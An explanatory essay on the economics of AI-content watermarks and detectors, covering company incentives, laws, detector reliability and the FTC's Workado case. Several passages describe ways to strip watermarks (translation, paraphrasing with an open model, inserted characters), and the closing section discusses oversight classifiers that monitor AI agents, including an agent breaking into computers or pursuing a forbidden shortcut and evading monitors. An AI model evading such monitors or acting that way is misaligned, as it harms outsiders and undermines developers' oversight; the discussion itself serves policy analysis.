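A watermark that is too weak to identify a single essay as AI-generated may still show how many essays came from AI. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater, which shows how widely a virus has spread in a town but not who has it. They argue that people should judge watermarks mainly by how well they measure AI content across a whole university, website or music service.

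Suppose users' editing has weakened a text watermark so much that marked posts average a z-score of only 1, while unmarked posts average 0. A detector with a threshold of 4 would catch about one marked post in 700. But a platform that checks 10,000 posts and finds an average z-score of 0.1 can estimate that 10% of them are marked. The margin of error is only about 2 percentage points, because random variation largely cancels out over so many posts.

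This could help institutions that want to change a policy instead of punishing individuals. A university could learn how much of its students' written work comes from AI and decide whether to replace essays with supervised exams. Susser and colleagues also give the example of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. It stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that hadn't been peer reviewed because it was receiving so many AI-written submissions. Moderators judged the growth of AI writing by rough signs, and watermarks could have helped them measure it.

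Content-only detectors can also estimate the total amount of AI-generated content, as Pew Research Center's study of web pages shows, but their error rates vary by topic and year. With a watermark, the provider knows in advance how unmarked text should score, so it can more reliably distinguish a small amount of AI content from false positives.

The estimate still depends on how strong the surviving marks are. In the example, an average z of 0.1 means that 10% of posts are marked only if marked posts average 1. If heavier editing had reduced their average to 0.5, the same result would mean 20%. A platform could estimate the strength by asking volunteers to edit marked texts as they usually would, but volunteers might edit differently from people who want to hide their use of AI. The estimate also misses text from models whose providers don't watermark. Susser and colleagues reply that a few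 large companies supply much of the market, so cooperation from those companies alone would cover a large share of AI content.

They also expect people to have less reason to remove marks if nobody uses them against individuals. If a university publishes only a total, a student gains nothing by removing the mark from her essay, provided the university keeps its promise and nobody else checks her work. Google's worldwide checker lets anyone test a single image or video, so people who share those have a reason to remove the mark even if platforms use it only to compile totals.

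## Whether AI companies and platforms gain by marking AI content

Even a good watermark only helps if an AI company is willing to use it. OpenAI had a text watermark at least two years before it used one in ChatGPT, and the risk of losing customers was one reason not to release it.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermarking scheme at OpenAI, which he describes in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* as the first for language models that he knows of. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark it had not released. According to Search Engine Journal, internal documents described it as "99.9% effective" and resistant to simple paraphrasing. A company survey found strong support worldwide for AI detection tools, but almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it watermarked their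 text.

People can hold both views because they want to know when others use AI but would rather others didn't know when they do. The people who use AI matter more to OpenAI than those who receive the output, because a student who generates an essay with a chatbot may be a subscriber, while the professor who receives it pays OpenAI nothing for it. If the 30% had each cut their use by a third, ChatGPT would have lost about a tenth of its use.

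In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes the company's explanation that users could defeat the watermark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI added that the watermark might affect some groups more than others. Easy removal can't fully explain the decision, since even a weak watermark would have made it possible to detect text from people who didn't try to remove it. But OpenAI may reasonably have worried that teachers would trust a negative result too much.

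### What OpenAI marks now

OpenAI now marks most kinds of content that its tools produce, but it treats text differently from everything else. OpenAI describes these arrangements:

| Content | Mark | Where it applies | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SynthID and Content Credentials | Worldwide | Anyone |
| Audio | SynthID | Worldwide | Anyone |
| PDFs | Content Credentials | Worldwide | Anyone |
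| ChatGPT text | textGrain, OpenAI's own watermark | EU only | Approved researchers |
| Text from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models | textGrain, if the other company turns it on | Worldwide | Approved researchers |

OpenAI released its public verification tool in May 2026, for images only. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the tool checks for both signed C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark, so that one can still work if the other is lost. In July the company added support for audio and a version that developers can build into their own software. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them.

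OpenAI began marking text in October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents this as a response to the EU's AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Text differs from images technically, and probably commercially too, because many people who generate an essay or a work report would rather hide that they used AI, which few people who generate a picture need to do.

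The textGrain watermark adjusts the model's word probabilities. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "cold" or "chilly". The software creates one set of probabilities that favours "cold" by 70% to 30% and another that favours "chilly" by the same margin. A secret key determines which set the model uses at that point, and the model chooses at random from it. The two sets average to the original 50% each, so the writing shouldn't change overall, but a detector with the key can look for the pattern.

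At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the rates were substantially lower for mathematics. Rates also varied by language in a test across the EU's 24 official languages, where OpenAI detected 69.0% of Spanish texts but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. It then strengthened the watermark for the languages with lower detection rates.

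These results are worse than those of the best content-only detectors. Pangram advertises a false positive rate a hundred times lower, and Desai and colleagues found that it caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. A school with access to Pangram would therefore gain little from textGrain on ordinary essays. The watermark would help more if chatbots wrote so much like people that content-only detectors stopped working.

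A professor can't use OpenAI's text detector on her students' essays. Citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, the company accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study how text watermarks work or how people understand the results. Restricting access also stops students from rewriting essays and retesting them until the watermark disappears, but most people who receive marked text are no better off than if it had no mark.

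### A game between two companies

A simple model shows why AI companies might all avoid marking text even if they would be better off if everyone did it. Two companies sell similar chatbots. The table gives their yearly profits in invented units, with company A's first:

| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | 105, 105 | 80, 130 |
| A doesn't mark | 130, 80 | 100, 100 |

When both companies mark their output, each earns 105 instead of 100, because people trust online text a little more and each company can more easily keep its own output out of its training data. Neither loses customers to the other, since both products carry marks. If only company A marks its output, customers who dislike watermarks move to company B.

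If B marks, A earns 105 by marking and 130 by not marking. If B doesn't mark, A earns 80 by marking and 100 by not marking. Whatever B does, A earns more by not marking, and the same is true for B. So neither marks and each earns 100, although each would earn 105 if both did. Nemecek and colleagues describe this pressure in the real market, where a company that marks first risks losing users to competitors that don't.

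The companies might escape the trap if each agreed to mark its text for as long as the other did. If A broke the agreement, it would gain 25 in the first year and lose 5 in every later year, because B would stop marking too. If A values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, those losses are worth 5 × d/(1 − d), which is more than 25 only if d is above 5/6, or about 83%. A patient company could meet that condition, but B would also have to notice that A had stopped, and it can't check A's text without A's secret key.

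A legal penalty for not marking works without such trust. If B marks, A gets 105 by marking and 130 by not marking, so the penalty must be above 25 for A to prefer marking. If B doesn't mark, A gets 80 by marking and 100 by not marking, so the penalty must be above 20. A penalty above 25 therefore makes marking the best choice whatever the rival does. At 22, one company would mark and the other would do better by paying the penalty.

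The effect of a fine depends on how likely a company is to be caught. If a regulator catches only one in ten companies that fail to mark AI content, a fine of 250 has the same expected cost as a penalty of 25 that is certain.

If the penalty is large enough, both companies mark their content, both earn 105 and neither pays the penalty. They could therefore support a law that requires marking, even though they wouldn't do it voluntarily. OpenAI contributed to the EU's code of practice on marking and publicly supports it. That fits the model, although a company may also support a rule it can't prevent so that it can influence the details.

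### How many customers leave

Whether a company gains by marking AI content depends heavily on how much business it loses when it marks alone. Anthropic provided some evidence in August 2026, when it announced a worldwide text watermark for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the AI Act as the reason and says the company had no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text two months later, but only in the EU.

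Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled Claude because of the watermark, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and had a plan that starts at $100 a month, was moving to Cursor and Grok. He worried that Claude would mark his own writing even if it had only translated it or corrected the spelling, which could cause trouble in workplaces with strict AI rules. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* describes other users with a similar fear that readers would assume AI had done all the work.

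Villarroya's fear is reasonable for translation, because Claude chooses every word, but less so for spelling, because a few corrections add almost no text that could carry the watermark. In both cases, the people who object may have followed the rules. A mark shows only that Claude processed the text, so it can harm honest users just as a detector that flags polished essays can.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations. The company had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so dozens of angry posts are weak evidence about its revenue. The early evidence suggests that a company that marks its content when competitors don't loses much less business than OpenAI's survey implied. But Anthropic made that statement within days of the announcement, and it had a strong incentive to play down any losses. Google was also already using SynthID in Gemini (InfoQ,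 2026), so Anthropic was not entirely alone in marking content.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests it still sees a downside. It watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only where the law requires it, even though it found no loss of quality and only a negligible effect on speed in its tests. It describes the regional launch as a way to learn from real use, so it may extend the watermark later. For now, an essay that a student generates in Boston carries no watermark, even if she submits it to a university in Paris.

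### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the case for marking. Most text watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, and a company can protect that software only on its own servers. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues explain that existing schemes require keeping the model's details secret, and present the first scheme designed for open models.

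An open model can undermine a leading chatbot's watermark even if it writes less well than the chatbot. Nemecek and colleagues had Google's Gemma-2-9b-it write 250 short passages with the SynthID text watermark. At a false positive rate of about 1%, they detected the watermark in 82% of the passages. They then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to paraphrase every passage without changing the information or the order of ideas, and the detection rate fell to 7%. When the second model added its own watermark, they detected that one in 43% of the paraphrases. A chain of AI tools is therefore unlikely to leave a detectable watermark unless the last tool adds its own, and a student can choose a tool that doesn't.

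In the game, open models reduce the companies' profits when both mark. Suppose some users then switch to an open model, so each company earns 95 instead of 105. If only one company marks, its rival earns 120 instead of 130, because some of the customers who leave the marking company choose the open model. A penalty above 25 for not marking still makes both companies mark. But each then earns 95, compared with 100 before the law, so both would have reason to oppose the law or seek a weak version of it.

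How much this matters depends on how many people would go to the trouble. Brookings, a think tank, argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content from popular models can be identified, and that watermarks will be of limited use where the stakes are high. Such watermarks would still help a website estimate how much AI text it hosts, though they would do little to stop a strongly motivated person with a little time from evading detection.

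### What platforms gain from labels

Platforms decide whether most people learn that a file carries a mark, because few people check for themselves. A platform earns money from the attention AI-generated content attracts, but loses money if that content drives away users or advertisers. Suppose a video site earns $1 million a day, including $100,000 from AI-generated clips. If labels halved viewing of those clips and people watched nothing else instead, the site would lose $50,000 a day, or 5% of its revenue. Labelling would be profitable only if it kept users or advertisers worth more than that. The site would lose less if viewers switched to clips made by people.

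Some platforms have decided that AI-generated content is a problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed, while LinkedIn is testing a button that readers can press when a post "seems like AI slop". The button measures whether readers are annoyed, which may matter more to LinkedIn's business than whether AI wrote the post. It could miss polished AI writing and penalise people who write in a dull corporate style.

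Substack, where readers subscribe to individual writers, has embedded Pangram's detector. The platform has more reason than most to care about authorship, because readers who pay for one person's thoughts may cancel if they discover that a chatbot wrote them. False alarms could also hurt Substack, because a popular writer who resents being flagged can take subscribers elsewhere.

Music streaming is different because listeners usually pay the service, not the artist. Susser and colleagues point out that AI-generated music competes with musicians for listeners' attention and may drive listeners away if it is bad. Royalty fraud is another problem. Suppose a service divides a fixed $1 million a month in royalties equally among 100 million plays, so each play earns 1 cent. If a fraudster uploads AI-generated songs and has bots play them 5 million times, each play earns about 0.95 cents and the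 fraudster collects about $48,000.

The service still pays out $1 million, so genuine musicians bear the whole loss. It has a direct reason to detect the fraud only if musicians threaten to leave or the bots cost it money in some other way. A detector for AI music would also miss bots that play human songs, and it would flag AI songs that plenty of real people may enjoy. The service would learn more about fraud from unusual listening patterns.

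Even a platform that wants to label AI content may struggle to use AI companies' marks. OpenAI offers free checks of images, audio and PDFs, but caps the number. It considers raising the cap for public-interest work such as fact-checking, but not for general business uses such as commercial fraud prevention. An insurer can test the service on a few photographs of dented cars, but might not be able to check every claim.

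Using a separate detector for each company's watermark also creates more false alarms. If a newsletter platform ran every post through ten text-watermark detectors, each with an independent false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 9.6% of human-written posts. To keep the total at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and would therefore miss more AI text. Substack's choice of Pangram makes sense because Pangram examines only the content and covers many companies' models in a single test.

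Labels can also mislead readers when only some AI content carries them. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. If a social network labels only images from companies that mark their output, a fake from another company's model may look more genuine than it would on a site with no labels.

### What the laws require

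The EU has changed the incentives most. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Models launched before that date had until 2 December to comply. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the Act's general exemption for open-source AI doesn't apply to this duty, so open-weight developers have to comply too. Enforcing the rule against someone who downloads an open-weight model and switches off the watermark would be much harder.

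A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the law, which applies whether or not they sign. About 190 organisations had signed the code by August, according to Anthropic, and Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that accepted the rules.

The code doesn't require watermarks in computer code or in text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), where they would be weak anyway. But this exempts much of the content that review sites most want to identify. The reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test were, on average, shorter than this limit.

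The EU also requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated content about matters of public interest, such as politics and health. CEPA, a think tank, reports an exception for content that has had genuine human review or editorial control. A newspaper can therefore avoid the label by having an editor check the article. The exception protects careful journalism, but it also gives publishers a reason to pass off a quick skim as a review.

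California's AI Transparency Act requires a disclosure that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is technically feasible. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment that the governor approved in October 2025 postponed it to align with the EU's timetable. This makes compliance easier for companies that sell in both places, since one system may satisfy both laws.

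The United States has no federal requirement to mark AI content. President Biden's 2023 executive order told agencies to develop standards for labelling it, but the Trump administration revoked the order in 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan asks the federal standards agency, NIST, for a voluntary benchmark for deepfake detection. Companies therefore have a reason to wait, because an American rule they spend money preparing for could be revoked.

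China's Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the Cyberspace Administration of China can enforce, have regulated synthetic content since January 2023. They make providers responsible for information security and require them to set up management structures and technical safeguards. Nemecek and colleagues describe this approach as more directive than Western models, with compulsory compliance and audits, but consider enforcement uneven. A mandate alone doesn't guarantee that marks will survive editing.

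The EU law has changed what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic both give it as their reason for watermarking text, and neither had watermarked its chatbot's text before 2026. But OpenAI leaves the text watermark off for business customers unless they turn it on, so a company that builds a humanizer on OpenAI's models can leave it off. On Microsoft's cloud service, watermark coverage varies among OpenAI's models. InfoQ reports that Anthropic, by contrast, watermarks Claude's text across its own products, its service for developers and partner clouds.

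### Compliance in form only

A company can obey a marking law without helping anyone identify AI content, which Nemecek and colleagues call symbolic compliance. Announcing that it marks AI content improves a company's reputation at little cost, while a robust watermark with a trustworthy public detector costs money and may drive customers away. Laws that require marks to be robust "as far as technically feasible" leave companies room to decide what is feasible.

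The game can include this option. Suppose a weak watermark costs a company only 5 units, because customers who dislike it can easily remove it. The table shows the company's profit when its rival uses a strong mark:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 30 for having no mark | Penalty of 30 for failing a detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak mark | 125 | 125 | 95 |
| Strong mark | 105 | 105 | 105 |

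If the law penalises only companies that don't mark their AI content at all, a weak mark is the most profitable choice. A strong mark becomes worthwhile only if the penalty depends on how well the mark works.

The law has no such test yet. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques on effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. It defined accessibility as how easily people can check for a mark and interpret the result, and interoperability as whether one system could detect marks from different companies. Today's text watermarks do badly on both. OpenAI limits its text detector to researchers, Anthropic asks people to register interest in using its own, and neither company's key can detect the other's mark. The code of practice doesn't name a marking technique because no single one meets every requirement.

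Nemecek and colleagues propose that in settings such as elections and education, a detector should have to find at least 90% of marked items after routine edits, with false positives at 1% or less, and an accredited auditor should verify the result. For the most critical uses, they would require 95% and 0.1%. They also want independent checks under real conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed the standard laboratory test for years before outside researchers measured their emissions on the road.

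When tested against the 90% standard, existing image and video watermarks passed, but text and audio watermarks fell well short. Even with unedited text, the SynthID detector found only 86.6% of 500 passages of up to 200 tokens, and OpenAI reports about 80% for psychology passages of that length, which is where the code's duty begins. After someone changes a quarter of the words, OpenAI's rate falls to 17%. A regulator would therefore have to demand something no company has yet achieved for text, or lower the standard to fit current technology and approve watermarks that a student can defeat in minutes.

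The regulator could set different standards for different media, starting with the 90% standard for images and video. For text, it could require companies to publish detection rates by length, language and type of edit, so that buyers and auditors know what a missing mark means. Penalties for failing to give auditors access would be easier to justify than penalties for failing to solve an open technical problem.

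Some evidence counts against the charge that compliance is purely symbolic. OpenAI published its unflattering detection rates and plans to release textGrain as open source. It is also working with outside researchers, including John Thickstun, who co-wrote the proposal to use watermarks to measure AI content across whole websites. Anthropic watermarks text even in countries where no law requires it, though it has not ruled out limiting the mark by region. If it does so once the technology allows, that would strongly suggest that competition still discourages marking wherever there is no penalty for not marking.

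## Whether buyers can tell a reliable detector from a poor one

Until AI companies mark text in a way that anyone can check, schools and publishers have to rely mostly on detectors that work from the content alone. These buyers seldom find out whether a verdict was right, so they struggle to judge how good their detector is.

### Why detectors are hard to judge

When an AI detector flags a student's essay, the university may not know who wrote it even after a hearing, so it can't easily tell whether the detector was right. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are an example, because few drivers can tell whether the part the mechanic replaced was really broken.

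A university can't tell much about a detector's reliability from the number of essays it flags. Suppose one detector flags 60 of 1,000 essays and a rival flags 100. The rival may have caught 40 more cheats or falsely accused 40 more honest students. Confessions confirm some flags, but hardly anyone confesses to using AI on an essay that the detector passed, so the university learns almost nothing about the AI-generated essays it missed.

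In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how poor products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows the quality. Suppose a good detector is worth $10 per student to a school and costs the vendor $7 to provide, while a poor one is worth $2 and costs $1. If half the detectors on sale are good and schools can't tell which, a school will pay at most the average value, $6. Vendors of good detectors then lose money and leave, and schools pay no more than $2 for the poor ones that remain. Good detectors would stay on sale only if they made up at least five-eighths of the market, which would raise the average value to at least $7.

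A humanizer's customer, by contrast, can immediately run the result through a detector, though she may not notice if the humanizer has changed a fact. A humanizer that plainly fails will lose customers within days, whereas a poor detector can keep them for years. Competition therefore puts more pressure on humanizer vendors than on detector vendors to improve their products.

### The Workado case

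In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, announced a case that closely resembles Akerlof's example. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, an Arizona company called Workado advertised that its detector could identify AI-generated text with 98.3% accuracy. From September 2023 to August 2024, the company offered unlimited use for $49 a month. The underlying model was free online. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT.

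Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and promised that it worked on text from several AI models. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text, and Workado did no tests of its own. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy across human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI texts. These results were public, but to find them a customer would have had to know which model Workado was using.

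The FTC's press release gives the tool's accuracy on general text as 53% and quotes an official who said it "did no better than a coin toss", but that figure is the share of AI text caught. If the 74.5% accuracy and the 53.2% catch rate come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would clear half. The tool was still much worse than advertised, but a school could easily misread a detector's test results if a regulator can.

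The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, bans Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep its test data, including records of how it kept training texts out of the tests. It must also email subscribers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine or refund. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A future violation could cost it up to $53,088, about as much as 90 customers would pay in a year at $49 a month.

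None of this lets customers see the evidence. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it replied that the order already dealt adequately with the problem. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include it. Other vendors can reduce their legal risk by calling a detector "trusted" or "advanced" instead of stating an accuracy figure that someone could test.

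### When detectors disagree

Buyers who try several detectors on the same text may end up more confused. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Detection False Economy* (2026) describes how the marketer Andy Betts wrote an article without AI and ran it through several well-known detectors. One scored it 100% AI, others gave 78% and 42%, and another classified it as human-written. A couple required payment to see the result. Betts doesn't name the products, so readers can't use the results to choose between them.

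The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* does name them. The Guild, which represents American writers, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors:

| Detector | Lowest AI score | Highest AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% |
| ZeroGPT | 5% | 76% |
| Sidekicker | 71% | 100% |

The test shows which products raise false alarms but not which ones catch AI text, so a program that scored every text 0% would have done as well as Pangram.

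The better commercial detectors disagree less often, but still often enough to matter. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 news articles that Pangram had classified as human and 500 that it had classified as AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of the first group but only 78.4% of the second, probably in part because the two products treat mixed texts differently. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite, found that the same two detectors disagreed on 19 of 105 articles. GPTZero classified 10 of the 19 as AI, and Pangram the other 9. A researcher estimating the total would therefore get almost the same answer from either detector, but whether each of those 19 articles was labelled as AI depended on which detector was used.

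Checking every flag with a second detector helps least when someone has used a humanizer. Karr and colleagues measured the agreement between Pangram and GPTZero with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two detectors agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. After humanizing, kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.20 for the older abstracts and from 0.54 to 0.22 for the recent ones.

Two detectors can also perform equally well on one kind of text and very differently on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in the RAID benchmark. On text co-written by people and a language model, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%. A school that tested both only on unedited chatbot essays would see no reason to prefer either.

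### What a buyer can test

Buyers can test a detector on texts of known origin, so detectors are not pure credence goods. A university, for example, can collect essays written before ChatGPT and have a chatbot write new ones. Even ten old articles are enough to show that a detector as bad as Sidekicker is unreliable.

Telling a good detector from an excellent one takes far more texts. Pangram advertises one false alarm in 10,000 human texts and puts Turnitin's advertised rate at about one in 200. If a professor tries 100 old essays, a detector with an error rate of one in 200 has a 61% chance of flagging none of them. The table shows how many human texts a detector would have to check without a false flag to establish, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below a given level. The costs assume 500-word texts at Pangram 4's price of 5 cents per 100 words.

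| Error rate to rule out | Human texts needed | Cost of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $75 |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | $150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $7,500 |

A detector that wrongly flags exactly one text in 10,000 would average three false flags in the last test and usually fail it. A fair test of Pangram's claim would therefore have to be even larger.

The tester also has to be sure that people wrote the texts. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blogger looked for Pangram's mistakes in books and traced every AI flag to material that an AI model from Mistral had added by mistake, including an invented table. A less careful tester would have reported these correct flags as false alarms.

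### Whether good detectors win customers

Published tests spare buyers much of this work, and Pangram ranks first in several of them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* reports an average accuracy of 0.982 for Pangram across several genres and AI models, followed by GPTZero with 0.909. Originality.ai, a paid detector, scored 0.897, the same as the free detector ImBD, so paying doesn't guarantee a better detector.

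Pangram has attracted well-known customers and investors, contrary to Akerlof's prediction. Its home page advertises that its accuracy is "3rd-Party Verified". Good results in a test they trust give buyers the information that Akerlof assumed they lacked.

Good software vendors also have an advantage over sellers of good second-hand cars. Developing an accurate classifier is expensive, but running it need not cost more than running a bad one. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas found that the most accurate detector, Pangram, was also the cheapest, at 2.3 cents per AI passage caught, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. Pangram's price per word has since risen about tenfold. Its reputation may now allow it to charge for quality, although newer versions may also cost more to run.

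Poor detectors stay in use because many customers never see the tests. Substack has the resources to compare products before it signs a contract, but a worried student is more likely to use whichever free checker comes up first in a search. Many universities already have Turnitin, but Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI and the Authors Guild did not include it in their tests, so these universities can't tell from the results whether they would gain by switching.

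### How independent the tests are

Researchers often depend on vendors for access to their detectors, and vendors use favourable results in their advertising. Jabarian and Imas appear fairly independent. They declared no conflicts of interest, chose their passages from public collections, and received funding from two University of Chicago centres and a Google research programme. Google sells AI models, but it has no obvious interest in which of the three commercial detectors does best.

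Epoch AI had a coding agent choose the authors and extract the passages, which left the testers less room to favour a product. It doesn't state who paid for access to the detectors. Pangram gave free access to Karr and colleagues, who thank the company in their paper but conclude that detector scores should not be used alone as evidence of misconduct. The free access evidently didn't secure a favourable result, though a vendor can still choose which researchers to help.

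Some research that Pangram promotes has closer ties to the company. *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* (Akinode, 2025) cites an accuracy test by University of Maryland researchers and, separately, the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues. All three researchers behind the accuracy test later worked on the newspaper study with Akinode and Pangram's chief executive. The web page discloses that Pangram collaborated on the newspaper study, and presents it as research that used the detector, not as a test of accuracy. A hurried buyer could easily miss that distinction under the heading "third-party".

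A detector's measured accuracy can depend as much on the choice of test texts as on who pays for the test. A journalist at Indicator noticed that Pangram tended to miss AI text that rhymed or repeated itself. In a set of 588 samples designed to exploit this weakness, Pangram labelled 86% as human. On its home page, Pangram reports 99.7% accuracy on its own AI-generated samples. Both figures can be correct, but the miss rate on rhyming and repetitive text matters more to a poetry magazine than to a law school.

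Published error rates also leave out some kinds of text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists, and warns of errors in text extracted from PDFs. A university that uploads whole theses as PDFs can't assume the advertised error rate applies.

Comparisons written by vendors deserve the most suspicion. Pangram's *AI Detector Accuracy Comparison* (2026) tests a detector from its rival Undetectable AI on nine AI texts and three human ones. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of all human writing would still have about a 30% chance of classifying all three human texts correctly.

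### What could help buyers

Jabarian and Imas propose routine public audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks. At the prices they recorded, running all their passages through the three commercial detectors would have cost about $1,900. California State University alone spent over 80 times as much on AI detection in 2025, so a group of universities could afford a much larger audit. If vendors paid instead, an auditor would have a reason to please them. Vendors could also train on the audit texts, give the auditor a special version or change the product after the audit. Auditors should therefore use fresh texts and ordinary customer accounts, and repeat the tests after each major update. They would also have to decide whether AI-polished writing counts as AI, or a vendor could choose whichever definition gave it the lowest error rate.

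Public benchmarks cost buyers nothing, since universities and research funders usually pay for them. However, a vendor can train on the texts once they are public, or advertise only the benchmarks on which it does well. A benchmark could keep some texts secret and replace them regularly, but someone would have to pay to maintain it. Researchers can test Open Pangram without asking the company, but the results may not apply to the company's commercial product.

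Originality.ai offers a bounty of $100 in credits for each human-written text that its detector wrongly flags, according to Gillham's *AI Detector False Positive and Bypass Bounty Program*. Only paying customers can claim, normally once a month, so a student whose university used the detector could not claim unless she also subscribed. The company doesn't pay for problems it already knows about. The scheme may well help Originality.ai improve its product, but buyers learn little from it unless the company publishes the claims it receives. A vendor that wanted to hide mistakes could reject valid claims or describe them as known problems. An independent body could run a better scheme, funded by all the vendors, that paid in cash and published every confirmed error. Even then, people would look for unusual texts, so the number of successful claims would not measure the error rate on ordinary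 essays.

Free access for researchers costs vendors little and has already produced critical findings. A vendor could still favour friendly researchers, withdraw access after a bad result or insist on approving papers before publication. Universities could prevent this by requiring vendors, by contract, to let any qualified researcher test the current version and publish without permission.

A warranty could let buyers tell good vendors from bad ones without understanding the tests. Suppose vendors promise $1,000 for every proven false alarm, and a university checks 10,000 human-written essays. If every false alarm were proven, a vendor with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would expect to pay $1,000, or 10 cents per essay. A vendor with a rate of 1 in 200 would expect to pay $50,000, or $5 per essay. Only the better vendor could offer the warranty at a low price.

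Innocent students often can't prove that they wrote their essays, and some students who cheated would also file claims. A vendor could also exclude short or AI-polished texts, just as humanizer vendors limit their guarantees to a small refund. It would be easier to base the warranty on an audit. If the auditor found more false positives than the contract allowed, the vendor would return part of the fee. Vendors would probably pass some of this cost on to their customers, but vendors with accurate detectors would have less to pass on.

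Courts or legislators could go further and make vendors compensate students for false accusations, which would put some of the cost on the companies that can improve the detectors. But a vendor could point to its warning that universities should not rely on a flag alone, and a small company might close before it paid anything. Lawmakers could split liability, holding vendors responsible for misleading error rates and universities for punishing students without other evidence. If vendors had to pay for every false alarm but not for misses, they would have a strong reason to raise their thresholds, which would let more AI-generated essays through.

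## What this means for classifiers that oversee AI systems

AI companies also run classifiers on their own products to check whether a customer is misusing a model or the model is doing something nobody authorised. Like a detector, an oversight classifier flags whatever scores above a threshold, so it also produces false positives and false negatives. However, the developer that pays for an oversight classifier also controls the system it checks.

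Some of these classifiers screen conversations. If a user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for help with a biological weapon, a classifier checks the request and the answer as Claude writes it, and can stop the answer partway. Others monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. They might detect that an agent has started breaking into another company's computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews the company's internal agents' work afterwards from measures that can block an action before it happens.

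### Who pays and who is harmed

| | Detector at a university | Classifier at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The university | The developer |
| Who suffers from a false alarm | Mostly the accused student | The user, and the developer if the user leaves |
| Who suffers from a miss | Classmates and employers | Mostly people outside the company |
| How common the target is | Often a few percent or more | Serious misuse may be 1 in 100,000 or less |
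| Who gains from evasion | Students and humanizer vendors | People seeking to misuse the model, or an agent pursuing a forbidden shortcut |

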